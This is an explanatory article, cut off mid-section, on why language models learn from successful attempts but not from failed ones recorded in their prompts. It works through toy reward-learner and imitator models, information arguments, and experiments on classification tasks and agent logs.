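# Why language models learn from successes but not from failures shown in their context

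## Background: rewards written into a prompt

In-context reinforcement learning is a way for a language model to improve at a task without any change to the model itself. The model makes an attempt, a person or a program scores it, and both the attempt and its score go into the prompt for the next attempt. After a few dozen rounds, the prompt contains a history of what worked and what did not. A person given this history would copy the successes and avoid the failures. Whether a language model does both is an open question, and it is more doubtful that it learns from the failures.

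### Prompts and demonstrations

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To produce an answer, a program repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The input text is called the prompt, or context, and the most text the model can handle is its context window. The probabilities depend only on the prompt and the network's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Developers normally don't change the weights once a model is in use, so any new information about a task has to be in the prompt.

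A language model can learn a good deal from its prompt without any change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, introduced the term in-context learning for this. GPT-3 received an instruction, then some demonstrations of the task, each an input with its correct output, and finally a new input to complete. There were typically between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. The paper called a prompt with an instruction but no demonstrations zero-shot.

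In-context learning means only that examples in the prompt change what the model does while its weights stay fixed. It is unclear how much the model learns from them. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from its training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes in-context learning as a way of activating knowledge that the model already has from training.

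### The model's own attempts as examples

Unlike demonstrations, in-context reinforcement learning doesn't require someone who knows the right answers. The examples are the model's own attempts, good and bad, each followed by a reward, which is a score written as a number or a sentence.

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which a model sorts bank customers' questions into 77 kinds of request. In ordinary in-context learning, the prompt contains a customer's question about a daily limit on automatic top-ups, followed by the label "automatic top up" from the dataset's answer key. More such pairs can follow, and then a new question without a label.

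In the reinforcement-learning version, the labels come from the model. The prompt begins with an instruction to use earlier feedback to make better predictions. The first example is a complaint from a customer whose transfer did not go through. The model's label, "declined transfer", is followed by feedback that it is correct and some praise. In the second example, a customer asks whether a PIN can be changed anywhere. The model's label, "verify top up", is followed by feedback that it is wrong and that the model can do better. The last example is a new question about what a customer needs for an identity check, and the prompt ends where its label should go.

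The feedback on the PIN question does not include the right label, and the prompt does not list the 77 labels, so the model can only find out which ones are correct by trying them. Researchers call this a contextual bandit problem, in which the model takes one action for each input and gets feedback only on that action.

An episode consists of one input, the model's attempt at it, and the reward. The attempt, which many papers call a trajectory, can be a label, as here, a whole program, or a long sequence of actions. An episode with a high or positive reward is a success, and one with a low, zero or negative reward is a failure.

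*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) writes the reward as a number after the word "Reward" and gives the model no other feedback. In one task, the model combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The same model, under a different prompt, rates each step from 0 to 3 by how likely the remaining numbers are to reach 24. Another task uses ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments that awards up to 100 points for completing sub-goals. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026), models write short programs, and the reward is the share of automatic tests that each program passes.

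### The general form

All of these fit one scheme. Reinforcement learning has a word, policy, for whatever determines the probability of each action in a given situation. Here the policy is the language model, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. In the notation of Kwon and colleagues, slightly simplified, the attempt $\tau_t$ in episode $t$ is a draw from

$$\tau_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid q, C_t), \qquad C_t = \big((\tau_1, r_1), (\tau_2, r_2), \ldots, (\tau_{t-1}, r_{t-1})\big).$$

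The task description is $q$, and $C_t$ is the list of earlier attempts with their rewards $r$. The list starts empty and grows by one attempt and its reward per episode. Since the model's weights $\theta$ never change, any difference between the first attempt and the fiftieth must come from $C_t$ or from chance.

The formula covers both tasks that repeat one problem and tasks that present a new one each episode. Song and colleagues, like Kwon and colleagues, repeatedly give the model the same problem, so a model that has solved it once can score well by copying its own solution. In the bank task, every episode has a new question, so each entry in the list must include its input along with the attempt and the reward. Copying still helps, but only if the model copies the right label for the current question.

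The formula also doesn't specify how to write an attempt and its reward as text. Kwon and colleagues call it direct in-context reinforcement learning when the prompt contains the raw attempt and its reward, with no summary. Other systems have a model write a reflection or a general lesson about each attempt, then add that to the prompt.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ after an episode. Its formula determines the effect of a bad result, which is typically to lower the probability of the actions that led to it. A reward written into a prompt is text with no such formula attached, so its effect depends on what the network learned in training about how such text continues.

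The term in-context reinforcement learning comes from research on networks trained specifically to do this, which Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) review in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later gave an existing language model such training, using games like Minesweeper and Wordle. The puzzle about failures, however, concerns off-the-shelf language models. Song and colleagues start from the hypothesis that these models already have the ability and need only the right prompt to show it.

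### Stalling and degrading

Whoever builds the prompt can leave episodes out. The simplest method that Monea and colleagues try includes as many past episodes as fit in the context window. A variant leaves out every episode with a reward of zero or less, so the context contains only successes.

In a success-only context, every attempt has the same positive verdict because the program that built the prompt has removed the failures, so the model doesn't have to distinguish good attempts from bad ones. The context looks very much like a set of demonstrations, except that the model had to produce the correct answers itself. If it never produces a correct label, its prompt will never contain one.

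Monea and colleagues found that models improved greatly when their contexts contained only successes, but the same models improved little or ended up worse than they started when failures were included too.

That finding covers two different outcomes, both measured against zero-shot performance, which is how well the model does with no earlier episodes in its prompt. A model stalls if its performance stays near that level however many failed episodes are added, and degrades if its performance falls below it.

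Stalling and degrading need different explanations. If failures had no influence on a model's output, a prompt full of them would leave the model stalled, so stalling may need no explanation beyond the model's failure to use the information. When the output degrades, something in the record must be making it worse, whether the failed attempt, the verdict on it or the amount of irrelevant text.

Prompts that mix successes and failures complicate this a little. If the model stalls on such a prompt, the failures are probably cancelling a benefit that the successes alone would have given. In a milder case, the model improves, but by less than it would without the failures. The failures still do harm here, even though the model has neither stalled nor degraded.

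Song and colleagues, however, say their method also learns from failed attempts. They regard methods that keep only the best-scoring examples as closer to imitation.

Accuracy alone cannot settle the disagreement, so several experiments look at what a model does with a particular failure. If the model answers the PIN question with the wrong label "verify top up" a second time, it has produced an attempt that was already in its prompt, which is called a replay. The surface form of the attempt is the literal string "verify top up", separate from the statement that it was wrong. An experimenter can keep the string and change the statement. With flipped rewards, for instance, "verify top up" would be marked correct in the prompt and "declined transfer" would be marked wrong.

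A tendency to replay can also show in the model's probabilities before it writes anything. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) defines the corrective gain of a recorded failure as the fall in the log-probability of the failed action once the record is in the prompt. The gain is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and a change of one nat multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.72. In a made-up example, the model gives "verify top up" a probability of 0.10 before the failure enters the prompt. A fall to 0.05 afterwards is a corrective gain of about 0.69 nats and makes the mistake half as likely, while a rise to 0.20 is a gain of about −0.69 nats and makes it twice as likely.

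Raising the probability of a wrong label does not always change the model's answer. Under greedy decoding, the model always writes the most probable next token, so a wrong label can double in probability and still not be chosen if another label remains more probable. When the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, the same increase makes the mistake more frequent.

### Logs of failed actions

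The question matters in practice because of agents. An agent is a language model together with a program, often called a harness, that carries out the actions the model writes, such as running a command or searching the web. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), an account of building the agent Manus, describes the usual cycle, in which the model chooses an action, the harness executes it, and the action and its result go at the end of the context for the next round. A typical Manus task at that time took around 50 actions.

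When an agent's action fails, almost every agent framework adds it to the context word for word, along with any error message, according to Gumaan. An agent's log is therefore very close to a prompt for in-context reinforcement learning, whether or not anybody designed it as one, because it contains attempts, each followed by some evidence of how it went.

Keeping a record of failures makes sense because an error message shows what does not work. If the model doesn't improve after seeing its failures, the log wastes space and money. If the model gets worse, the log may help cause the mistakes it should prevent, and each repeated mistake adds another copy to the context. Agents often get stuck repeating a call that has already failed, so frameworks include loop detectors and step limits.

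People who build agents give conflicting advice. Ji recommends leaving failed attempts in the context, arguing that the model is less likely to repeat a failure it can see. Editing the context can also raise costs. Model providers charge less for the opening stretch of a prompt if they have processed it before (a tenth of the normal price for Claude Sonnet in mid-2025), and changing earlier text forfeits the discount from that point on. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its programming agent Claude Code, instead advises users to clear the context and start again with a better prompt after two failed corrections of the same problem.

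Both recommendations draw on experience with products, and neither document reports a measurement. They also differ less than they seem to. Anthropic recommends leaving the failed attempts out of the fresh prompt but including what the user learned from them. Ji follows his advice about wrong turns with a warning that language models imitate whatever pattern of behaviour fills their context. For example, an agent reviewing a batch of twenty résumés tends to repeat similar actions because the context is full of them. If this holds for actions in general, there is no obvious reason why it wouldn't hold for failed ones.

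## What a reward learner and an imitator would each do with a failure

A model that doesn't learn from failures shown in its context may be bad at reinforcement learning, or it may be doing what a simple reinforcement learner does. It is hard to tell which without knowing how a learner driven by rewards and one that only copies would each treat a failure. We can work out both using a toy problem with three possible answers.

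### Learning from the reward

Suppose the customer's question about changing a PIN has only three possible labels. The model gives "verify top up" a probability of 0.6, "change PIN" 0.3 and "PIN blocked" 0.1. It picks "verify top up" and gets a reward.

Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms that adjust a policy in whatever direction raises the expected reward. The policy here is a softmax, which means that each action $a$ has a number $H(a)$, called its logit, and its probability $\pi(a)$ is $e^{H(a)}$ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all actions. If the learner takes action $A$ and receives reward $R$, each logit changes by

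$$\Delta H(a) = \alpha \, R \, \big(\mathbf{1}[a = A] - \pi(a)\big).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $\mathbf{1}[a = A]$ is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others.

Let $\alpha$ be 1. After a reward of +1, the logit of "verify top up" rises by 0.4, while those of "change PIN" and "PIN blocked" fall by 0.3 and 0.1, so the probabilities become 0.741, 0.184 and 0.075. A reward of −1 reverses the signs of these changes, and the probabilities become 0.438, 0.441 and 0.120. The feedback did not favour "change PIN" over "PIN blocked", but "change PIN" gained far more because the rule raises the logits of the untried actions in proportion to their current probabilities.

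A reward of 0 changes nothing, since $R$ multiplies everything else. If successes earn 1 and failures earn 0, this learner learns only from its successes.

The same holds for language models whose weights are being trained. The rule above is the simplest case of an algorithm named REINFORCE. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, compares it with plain imitation of successes. Let $\rho$ be the policy's success rate, and let $\ell$ be the imitation loss, the average negative log-probability that the policy assigns to the actions in its successful attempts. Then, for a policy that has just produced those attempts,

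$$-\nabla_\theta \, \ell = \frac{1}{\rho}\, \nabla_\theta \, \rho .$$

The left side is the direction that improves imitation of successes, and the right side is the direction that raises the success rate, apart from a positive factor that only affects the step size. *Limite 1B* (2026), a language model's technical report, contains the same derivation for training on correct answers.

So stalling on a prompt full of failures doesn't refute reinforcement learning. The most basic reward learner would stall too.

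### The baseline

Most practical methods subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward, so $R - b$ replaces $R$ in the rule. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh use the average of all rewards so far as the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, a reward of 0 counts as −0.5. The failed attempt at "verify top up" then moves the probabilities to 0.520, 0.369 and 0.111, so the learner is less likely to repeat its mistake.

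The baseline does not change the average update. Suppose that "change PIN" is the right label and the other two always fail. Without a baseline, the logit of "verify top up" changes only when the learner picks "change PIN". This happens in 30% of attempts and lowers the logit by 0.6 each time, an average fall of 0.18 per attempt. With a baseline of 0.5, the failures of "verify top up" contribute −0.12, the successes of "change PIN" contribute −0.09, and the failures of "PIN blocked" contribute +0.03. The total is again −0.18, but part of it now comes from failures.

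This matters because real learners see a limited number of attempts, and it can take many for their results to approach the average. *Zero Collapse* (2026), a study of environments where the reward drops abruptly to zero, reports that a baseline made plain REINFORCE much steadier at a low learning rate, but not at one ten times higher. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares two ways of training a language model. The plain REINFORCE direction, which gets nothing from attempts with zero reward, did significantly worse than a direction that uses them. Failures are therefore useful when the weights can change.

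Even with a baseline, a reward learner learns nothing from a record of only failures. The average reward $b$ is then 0, so $R - b$ is also 0 and the probabilities don't change. The learner would start to use the failures only after its first success.

A single failure can also make a reward learner less likely to give the right answer. Suppose it tries "PIN blocked" with a baseline of 0.5 and fails. Most of the probability that "PIN blocked" loses goes to "verify top up", which was already the most likely answer, and the probability of the right answer falls from 0.300 to 0.285. But averaged over the failures this learner would actually make, the probability of the right answer rises.

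A baseline that is too low does more lasting damage. With $b = -1$, a reward of 0 counts as +1, and the failure raises "verify top up" to 0.741, just as a success did before. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (*Beyond variance reduction*, 2020) call this committal behaviour, meaning that the learner becomes more likely to repeat its last action, however bad it was. They ran a variant of the policy gradient 100 times, with a baseline of −1, on a choice between two options whose rewards were always 1 and always 0. Depending on the step size, 5%, 14% or 22% of the runs settled on the option with reward 0. They also proved that such a learner has a positive probability of choosing that option forever.

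A reward learner can therefore ignore a failure, avoid it or repeat it, depending on the baseline. But with any baseline, it responds differently to success and failure. With $b = -1$, failure raises "verify top up" to 0.741 and success raises it to 0.844. The gap between the two logits is $\alpha(1 - \pi(A))$ times the difference in reward, so it doesn't depend on $b$. Experimenters can therefore look for this gap even though a prompt doesn't specify a baseline. The word "wrong" after a label could act like a 0, a −1 or something in between, but in each case a reward learner must respond differently when the same label is followed by "correct".

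The learning rate may also differ between good and bad outcomes, and psychologists estimate that difference from people's or models' choices. A learner with a very low rate for bad outcomes would be hard to distinguish from one that ignores them.

### Learning by copying

An imitator has no use for the reward. In a minimal version, it mixes the probabilities it started with, $\pi_0$, and the frequency $f$ of each action in the prompt:

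$$\pi(a) = (1 - w)\,\pi_0(a) + w\, f(a).$$

Let the weight $w$ be 0.2. After one failed attempt at "verify top up", that label is the only one in the record, so its frequency is 1. Its probability rises from 0.6 to 0.68, while "change PIN" falls to 0.24 and "PIN blocked" to 0.08. A success would have had the same effect, because the verdict doesn't appear in the formula.

This is a caricature, but language models do have mechanisms for copying. Gumaan cites Olsson and colleagues (2022) on induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier stretch of text matching the current one and predict whatever followed it. He also cites Xu and colleagues (2022), who found that a sentence becomes more likely each time it appears in the context. Other parts of the network suppress copying, so how strongly a model tends to copy in any given prompt has to be measured.

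An imitator's accuracy depends on which attempts are in the prompt. Suppose again that "change PIN" is right, so the model starts at 30%. Accuracy drops to 24% if the prompt contains only failures and rises to 44% if it contains only successes. If the prompt contains all of the model's own attempts, each label appears on average about as often as the model would have picked it, so average accuracy stays at 30%. Individual runs still drift towards the labels the model happened to try early.

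A real model could both respond to the verdict and copy the label. If the reward learner with a baseline of 0.5 first lowers the probability of "verify top up" to 0.520, then mixes in the record with a weight of 0.2, the probability ends at about 0.62, slightly above where it began. This model has used the reward correctly and is still more likely to repeat its mistake. So more frequent repetition is evidence of copying, but it doesn't show that the reward had no effect.

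### How much a failure can teach

An ideal learner would differ from both the reward learner and the imitator. If exactly one label is right and the feedback is reliable, it would respond to being told that "verify top up" is wrong by moving all of that label's probability to the other labels, in proportion to the probabilities they already had. "Change PIN" would then have a probability of 0.75 and "PIN blocked" 0.25.

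Even for this learner, a success and a failure rarely carry the same amount of information. An outcome with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a surprising outcome is more informative than an expected one. The full bank task has 77 labels. If they are equally likely, a success has probability 1/77 and carries 6.27 bits, enough to identify the correct label. A failure carries 0.02 bits because it leaves 76 candidates.

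Failures are far more common, though. An attempt yields about 0.10 bits on average, of which failures supply nearly a fifth. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives the general formula for this average,

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $p$ is now the probability of success. It peaks at 1 bit when success and failure are equally likely, and falls to about 0.54 bits when one attempt in eight succeeds.

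Even before it gets any feedback, a model favors some of the 77 labels over others. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models Monea and colleagues tested, had a zero-shot accuracy of 6.2% on the bank task. At that rate, a success provides about 4 bits of information and a failure about 0.09. The imbalance is smaller than if all the labels were equally likely, but still large. A success is also useful for more questions. Every question in the bank task is new, so a confirmed label can serve as a worked example for all of them, while ruling out "verify top up" for the PIN question helps only with questions much like it.

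With two equally likely options, a success and a failure each carry 1 bit of information, because learning that one option is wrong reveals that the other is right. If the model was 60% confident in its answer, a failure carries 1.32 bits and a success only 0.74. If the asymmetry in learning came only from differences in information, it would therefore shrink as the model's accuracy rose and reverse above 50%, where a single failure carries more information than a single success.

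The difference in information between successes and failures can explain why failures help less, but it can't easily explain why they would do harm. An ideal learner shown a batch of failures on top of its successes can always ignore the failures, so it should not expect to do worse, with two exceptions. First, it may deliberately try an untested label, accepting a worse result now for a better one later. Second, the context window is finite. Monea and colleagues' simplest method drops the oldest episodes once the window is full, so a stream of failures can push out successes. To show that the failures themselves do harm, an experiment has to keep the successes in the context.

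### When the filter applies the reward

Monea and colleagues' success-only method resembles an older technique called filtered behaviour cloning. Ordinary behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the actions in recorded demonstrations, without using rewards. *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets* (2021) explains that the filtered version discards or down-weights the poor demonstrations and clones the good ones. Song and colleagues also use the term "filtered behaviour cloning" for prompting methods that keep only the best-scoring examples.

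The toy imitator shows why the name fits. If "verify top up" fails, the program that builds the prompt discards the episode, and the probabilities stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If "change PIN" succeeds, the program keeps the episode, and the probabilities become 0.48, 0.44 and 0.08. Accuracy rises from 30% to 44% even though the imitator can't read rewards, because the program uses the reward to choose what the imitator copies.

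Monea and colleagues still count their method as reinforcement learning, since the model has to find the right answers itself. That description fits the model and the program together, which search, get scored and keep what works. By Russo's equation, training on successes even points in the same direction as REINFORCE. But none of this shows that the model itself uses the reward. Moeini and colleagues define reinforcement-learning algorithms broadly enough to include imitation learning, so calling the method reinforcement learning doesn't settle whether the reward has its effect in the program or in the model.

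Developers who train weights also discard failures, because training that lowers the probability of failed attempts can wreck a model. A log-probability has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing it down indefinitely. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that removing the failures gives the objective an upper limit and makes training stable. Russo proves that exactly imitating a policy's successes can't lower its success rate, but may barely raise it. In his example, a policy chooses at random between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating its successes raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the available improvement.

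Filtering out failed attempts can discard useful actions when the attempts are long. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) gives the example of navigation, where a route that misses its goal may include parts of a route that reaches it. Similarly, an agent's failed run of fifty actions may contain forty good ones. Filtering out the run removes those too, though an imitator might have benefited from copying some of them. The prediction that failures harm an imitator is therefore most reliable for short answers that are simply wrong.

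The filter could also be inside the model. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes policies that take the desired level of performance as an input and imitate the behaviour associated with that level in their training data. A language model might do something similar with a prompt, copying the attempts marked "correct" and ignoring the rest. It would be an imitator that uses the reward, so flipped labels would mislead it just as they would a reward learner.

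A reward learner contrasts most clearly with an imitator that ignores rewards, and Kwon and colleagues designed their experiments around this contrast. If the model is doing reinforcement learning, an attempt's reward should control how often the model repeats it, and reversing the rewards should eliminate the improvement. If the model is imitating, showing it an attempt should make it more likely to repeat that attempt, whatever the reward. The table applies this comparison to the toy learners, with rewards of 0 and 1 and, for learners that have a baseline, a baseline between them.

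| | Reward learner, no baseline | Reward learner, baseline | Imitator that ignores rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalling | Expected if the prompt has only failures | Expected only if the baseline has sunk to 0 | Expected on average if the prompt has all its own attempts |
| Degrading | Not expected | Possible after a single failure, not on average | Expected if the share of failures in the prompt is above the model's zero-shot failure rate |
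| Flipped rewards | Moves towards bad attempts | Moves towards bad attempts | No effect |
| Replay of a recorded failure | Unchanged | Less frequent | More frequent |

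## Learning runs with successes only, failures only and both

One way to test these predictions is to give a model the same stream of questions several times, changing only which of its own episodes go into the prompt. Monea and colleagues did this in *LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners* (October 2024, revised September 2025). Wu, Tam and colleagues had already reported the asymmetry in *StreamBench* (June 2024), where telling a model its answer was wrong did not help it learn from the mistake. But Monea and colleagues varied the rewards more thoroughly, so their results are better evidence about the cause.

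The researchers used five classification tasks. Banking77 is the bank task, which has 77 kinds of request. CLINC150 has 150 kinds of request on many subjects, and NLU has 68 kinds of command for a household robot. In TREC, the model sorts questions by what they ask about, using 6 broad categories in one version and 50 narrow ones in the other (TREC-fine). Each run had 10,000 questions, or 5,000 for the two TREC tasks, always in the same order. The model wrote a label straight after each question and then got a right-or-wrong verdict, as in the bank example. Every 500 questions, the researchers also measured accuracy on 500 separate test questions.

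The models were small or mid-sized ones from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B (8B means 8 billion weights), Qwen2.5 in seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B, and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B.

### Three ways to fill the prompt

The simplest procedure, Naive, keeps every episode until the context window is full, then drops the oldest. Llama's window holds about 1,670 Banking77 episodes, so it fills about a sixth of the way through the run.

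Naive+ is the same, but with a success-only context.

The third procedure, Stochastic, also saves only successes, but it builds a new prompt for each question by including each saved success with a probability of 0.1. With 4,000 saved successes, each prompt contains a different random set of about 400. Language models are sensitive to which examples they see, so changing the examples makes the model try labels it otherwise wouldn't.

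On Banking77, Llama's accuracy fell from 17.2% to 10.4% under Naive, but rose from 15.2% to 64.8% under Naive+ and from 17.2% to 66.0% under Stochastic. It reached 84.6% when its prompt contained correct labels from the answer key. Naive+ and Stochastic achieved most of that improvement using only labels the model had found itself.

Monea and colleagues also report regret, the reward a learner loses by not always making the best choice. With right-or-wrong rewards, this is the number of errors over the run. Llama made 8,755 errors in 10,000 questions under Naive, 4,358 under Naive+ and 4,613 under Stochastic. Stochastic ended slightly more accurate than Naive+, although it made more errors over the whole run.

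The other tasks gave similar results. Across all five tasks with Llama and the 7B version of Qwen, Naive ended above its zero-shot accuracy in four runs, by at most 11 points, and below it in the other six. Naive+ and Stochastic improved in every run, by at least 29 points.

### What the verdicts contribute

To see how much the verdicts matter, Monea and colleagues ran Llama under six conditions on Banking77 and CLINC150. In four, they left out the verdicts, showed only failures, showed only successes, or showed both. In the other two, they showed both but reversed 10% or all of the verdicts. They tried each condition with every eligible episode in the prompt, as in Naive, and with a random tenth of them, as in Stochastic. The table gives percent accuracy at the end of the run.

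| Episodes in the prompt | Banking77, Naive | Banking77, Stochastic | CLINC150, Naive | CLINC150, Stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 15.2–15.6 | 17.2 | 9.2 | 24.6 |
| All, without verdicts | 3.4 | 30.8 | 5.6 | 38.8 |
| Failures only | 6.0 | 21.4 | 8.2 | 20.8 |
| Successes only | 64.8 | 66.0 | 83.6 | 81.4 |
| Successes and failures | 18.4 | 45.8 | 17.0 | 58.2 |
| Both, 10% of verdicts reversed | 17.4 | 39.4 | 14.6 | 58.6 |
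| Both, all verdicts reversed | 9.8 | 28.2 | 9.8 | 44.8 |

Runs with successes only do best everywhere, by a wide margin. With failures only, Llama scores 6.0% on Banking77 under Naive, less than half its zero-shot accuracy. The same procedure without verdicts does even worse, at 3.4%, so the drop isn't specific to attempts marked as wrong. Llama seems to do badly whenever its prompt fills with its own unfiltered answers.

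Monea and colleagues call the effect of showing only failures "catastrophic", which fits the Naive result on Banking77 better than the Stochastic results. Under Stochastic, accuracy ended about four points above zero-shot on Banking77 and four points below it on CLINC150, and with 500 test questions, either difference could be chance. The error counts also suggest that accuracy changed little. A model that stayed at 17.2% accuracy throughout would make 8,280 errors on Banking77, and the failure-only run made 7,814. On CLINC150, the corresponding figures are 7,540 and 7,496. A model that imitated its examples and ignored the verdicts should have got worse when shown only wrong answers, so something must have offset them, perhaps the verdicts or perhaps just seeing what kind of labels the task uses.

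Under Stochastic, unlabelled episodes helped more than labelled failures, by 9 points on Banking77 and 18 on CLINC150. The unlabelled prompts include correct answers, though nothing marks them as correct. Judging by the error count, about 290 of the roughly 1,000 attempts in the last Banking77 prompts were right. Llama evidently gained more from these unmarked correct answers than from wrong answers accurately labelled as wrong.

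The results with reversed verdicts are harder to reconcile with the paper's text. Monea and colleagues acknowledge some learning from missing or reversed rewards but call it "relatively minimal". Yet with every verdict reversed, Llama's accuracy on CLINC150 under Stochastic rose from 24.6% to 44.8%, which is 60% of its gain with true verdicts. On Banking77, the share was 38%. A model learning from the rewards would have moved towards the attempts marked as correct, all of which were wrong, so its accuracy should have fallen.

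Monea and colleagues connect this learning to a known effect, in which in-context examples help by showing what a task's inputs and labels look like, even when the labels are wrong. Their results fit this explanation well, since Llama performed about the same with reversed verdicts as with no verdicts.

True verdicts did help, though. When the prompt included both successes and failures, accuracy was 15 to 19 points higher with true verdicts than with none, and 13 to 18 points higher than with reversed verdicts. A model that only imitated its examples and ignored rewards would show no such gap. A single verdict probably has a smaller effect than this gap suggests, because the model writes its own examples. If true verdicts make it slightly more accurate early on, its later prompts contain more correct answers to copy, and the advantage grows.

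How much the rewards matter varies across other settings. Kwon and colleagues had models attempt the same task repeatedly and found that flipping the rewards did almost no harm. Song and colleagues found that performance dropped without the reward. In *PARL* (2025), a language model played simple games with its history in the prompt. With random rewards, it did not learn any of them effectively, and in Frozen Lake it never reached the goal.

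### Other differences between the runs

Temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, was one of several things that changed along with the failures. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal before the model samples from them. Monea and colleagues ran Naive and Stochastic at a temperature of 1.0 but Naive+ at 2.0, because they found that Naive+ learned better there. The contrast between 10.4% and 64.8% on Banking77 therefore comes from runs that differed in both filtering and temperature. In the table's Naive columns, where all runs used 2.0, keeping the failures gave 18.4% and removing them gave 64.8%, so temperature explains little of the difference.

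It does affect the starting points. Llama's zero-shot accuracy on CLINC150 is 9.2% at 2.0, compared with 24.6% at 1.0. The mixed Naive run ended at 17.0%, which is above the zero-shot accuracy at 2.0 but below that at 1.0.

The runs also differed in how many successes the prompt contained. Judging by its accuracy at the end, the mixed Naive run on Banking77 would have had roughly 300 successes in a window of 1,670 episodes, while the success-only run had enough to fill the window. The success-only run's advantage could therefore come from having five times as many good examples, with the failures doing no harm except taking up space.

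Stochastic gives a better comparison because its prompts never filled the context window. By the end, they contained about 400 successes and 600 failures in the mixed run, and about 540 successes in the success-only run. The mixed run had fewer successes partly because the failures made the model less accurate, and the difference seems too small to explain a gap of 20 points in final accuracy. The success-only run averaged 54% over all 10,000 questions, even though its early prompts contained few successes or none, while the mixed run had reached only 46% by the end. So the failures probably did harm in themselves, though this doesn't show whether the cause was the wrong labels, the negative verdicts or the extra text.

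Wu and colleagues ran GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku on seven datasets, including database queries, Python programming and medical diagnosis. They kept the temperature at 0 and the number of episodes fixed. Their program retrieves the past episodes most similar to the new question, 16 on most datasets. In the diagnosis task, which has 49 possible diagnoses, the three models averaged 52.9% zero-shot, 54.0% with successes and failures in the memory, and 70.6% with successes only. When the program retrieved only failures, performance sometimes fell below zero-shot.

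The mixed memory still beat zero-shot on six of the seven datasets, all but Python programming, so the failures mostly reduced the improvement without eliminating it. Because the number of episodes was fixed, each failure in the prompt took the place of a success, so this experiment can't show whether including a failure is worse than leaving its place empty. The mixed memory did slightly better than the successes-only memory in one case, when GPT-3.5 answered questions about supporting documents (56.7% against 55.8%).

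In both experiments, every question is new, so a model never retries one it got wrong. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) reports that agents learning from tasks they initially failed can fix those failures but have difficulty applying what they learned to other tasks. Monea and colleagues' models had to generalise from every failure, so their results may underestimate how useful a failure is when the same task comes up again.

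Failures carry little information when a task has 77 or 150 labels, which partly explains why models don't learn from them. But on TREC, which has only 6 labels, Llama started at 47.6% accuracy, where a success and a failure carry about the same amount of information. Naive still lowered Llama's accuracy to 41.2%, and Qwen's from 43.0% to 29.2%.

Each of these figures is also a single accuracy, with no measure of how much it would vary if the run were repeated. This matters little for a gap of 46 points, but a good deal for small gaps, such as the six points of higher accuracy with reversed verdicts than with missing ones on CLINC150 under Stochastic.

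### Meaningless labels and larger models

A model can guess which questions a label like "declined transfer" fits, so it might do well just by recognising the task. To test this, Monea and colleagues replaced the labels with meaningless ones. Llama's zero-shot accuracy on Banking77 dropped to 2%, close to chance. With only successes in its context, it reached 45.4% under Naive+ and 35.0% under Stochastic, so it must have learned from the prompt which label goes with which questions.

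Naive learned nothing, ending at 1.8%. Gemini's Naive run was even worse, with only 4 correct answers in 10,000 questions, while random guessing among 77 labels would have produced about 130. Gemini's million-token window had room for the whole run, so the failures weren't pushing any successes out. In principle, thousands of failures could have narrowed down the right labels by elimination, but only if the model tried different labels, since repeating the same wrong answer adds no new information.

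The filter has its own weakness, since it saves nothing until the model guesses right. Under Stochastic, Gemini reached only 21.4% on Banking77 with meaningless labels. When the researchers gave it starting examples that introduced the labels, it began at 44.0% and reached 79.2%. But with starting examples, Llama ended at only 3.6% on TREC-fine under Stochastic, against 25.8% without them. Exploration is also harder to interpret when labels have meanings. *Semantic Bandits* (2026), a later study of models choosing among options, finds that the connotations of the options' names bias which ones a model tries.

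Larger models learn more from successes. On Banking77 under Stochastic, final accuracy rose from 36.4% with the 0.5B version of Qwen2.5 to 72.2% with the 7B version and 79.4% with the 72B version. Under Naive+, accuracy rose less consistently with size, and the 72B version reached 59.2%.

There is less evidence on whether size helps with failures. Monea and colleagues give each run a stability score. For the 72B model, the score was negative on four of the five tasks under Naive and at least 0.6 on all five under Stochastic. So up to that size, a larger model doesn't seem to make a mixed prompt safe. However, the 72B model dates from 2024 and is far behind those of late 2026.

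### Poor exploration or no reasoning about mistakes

Monea and colleagues offer two explanations. The main one is that language models explore poorly. By the end of the Naive run on Banking77, Llama was giving just a few of the 77 labels, whatever the question. A model that does this finds few new correct answers, and its prompt fills up with the same repeated mistakes.

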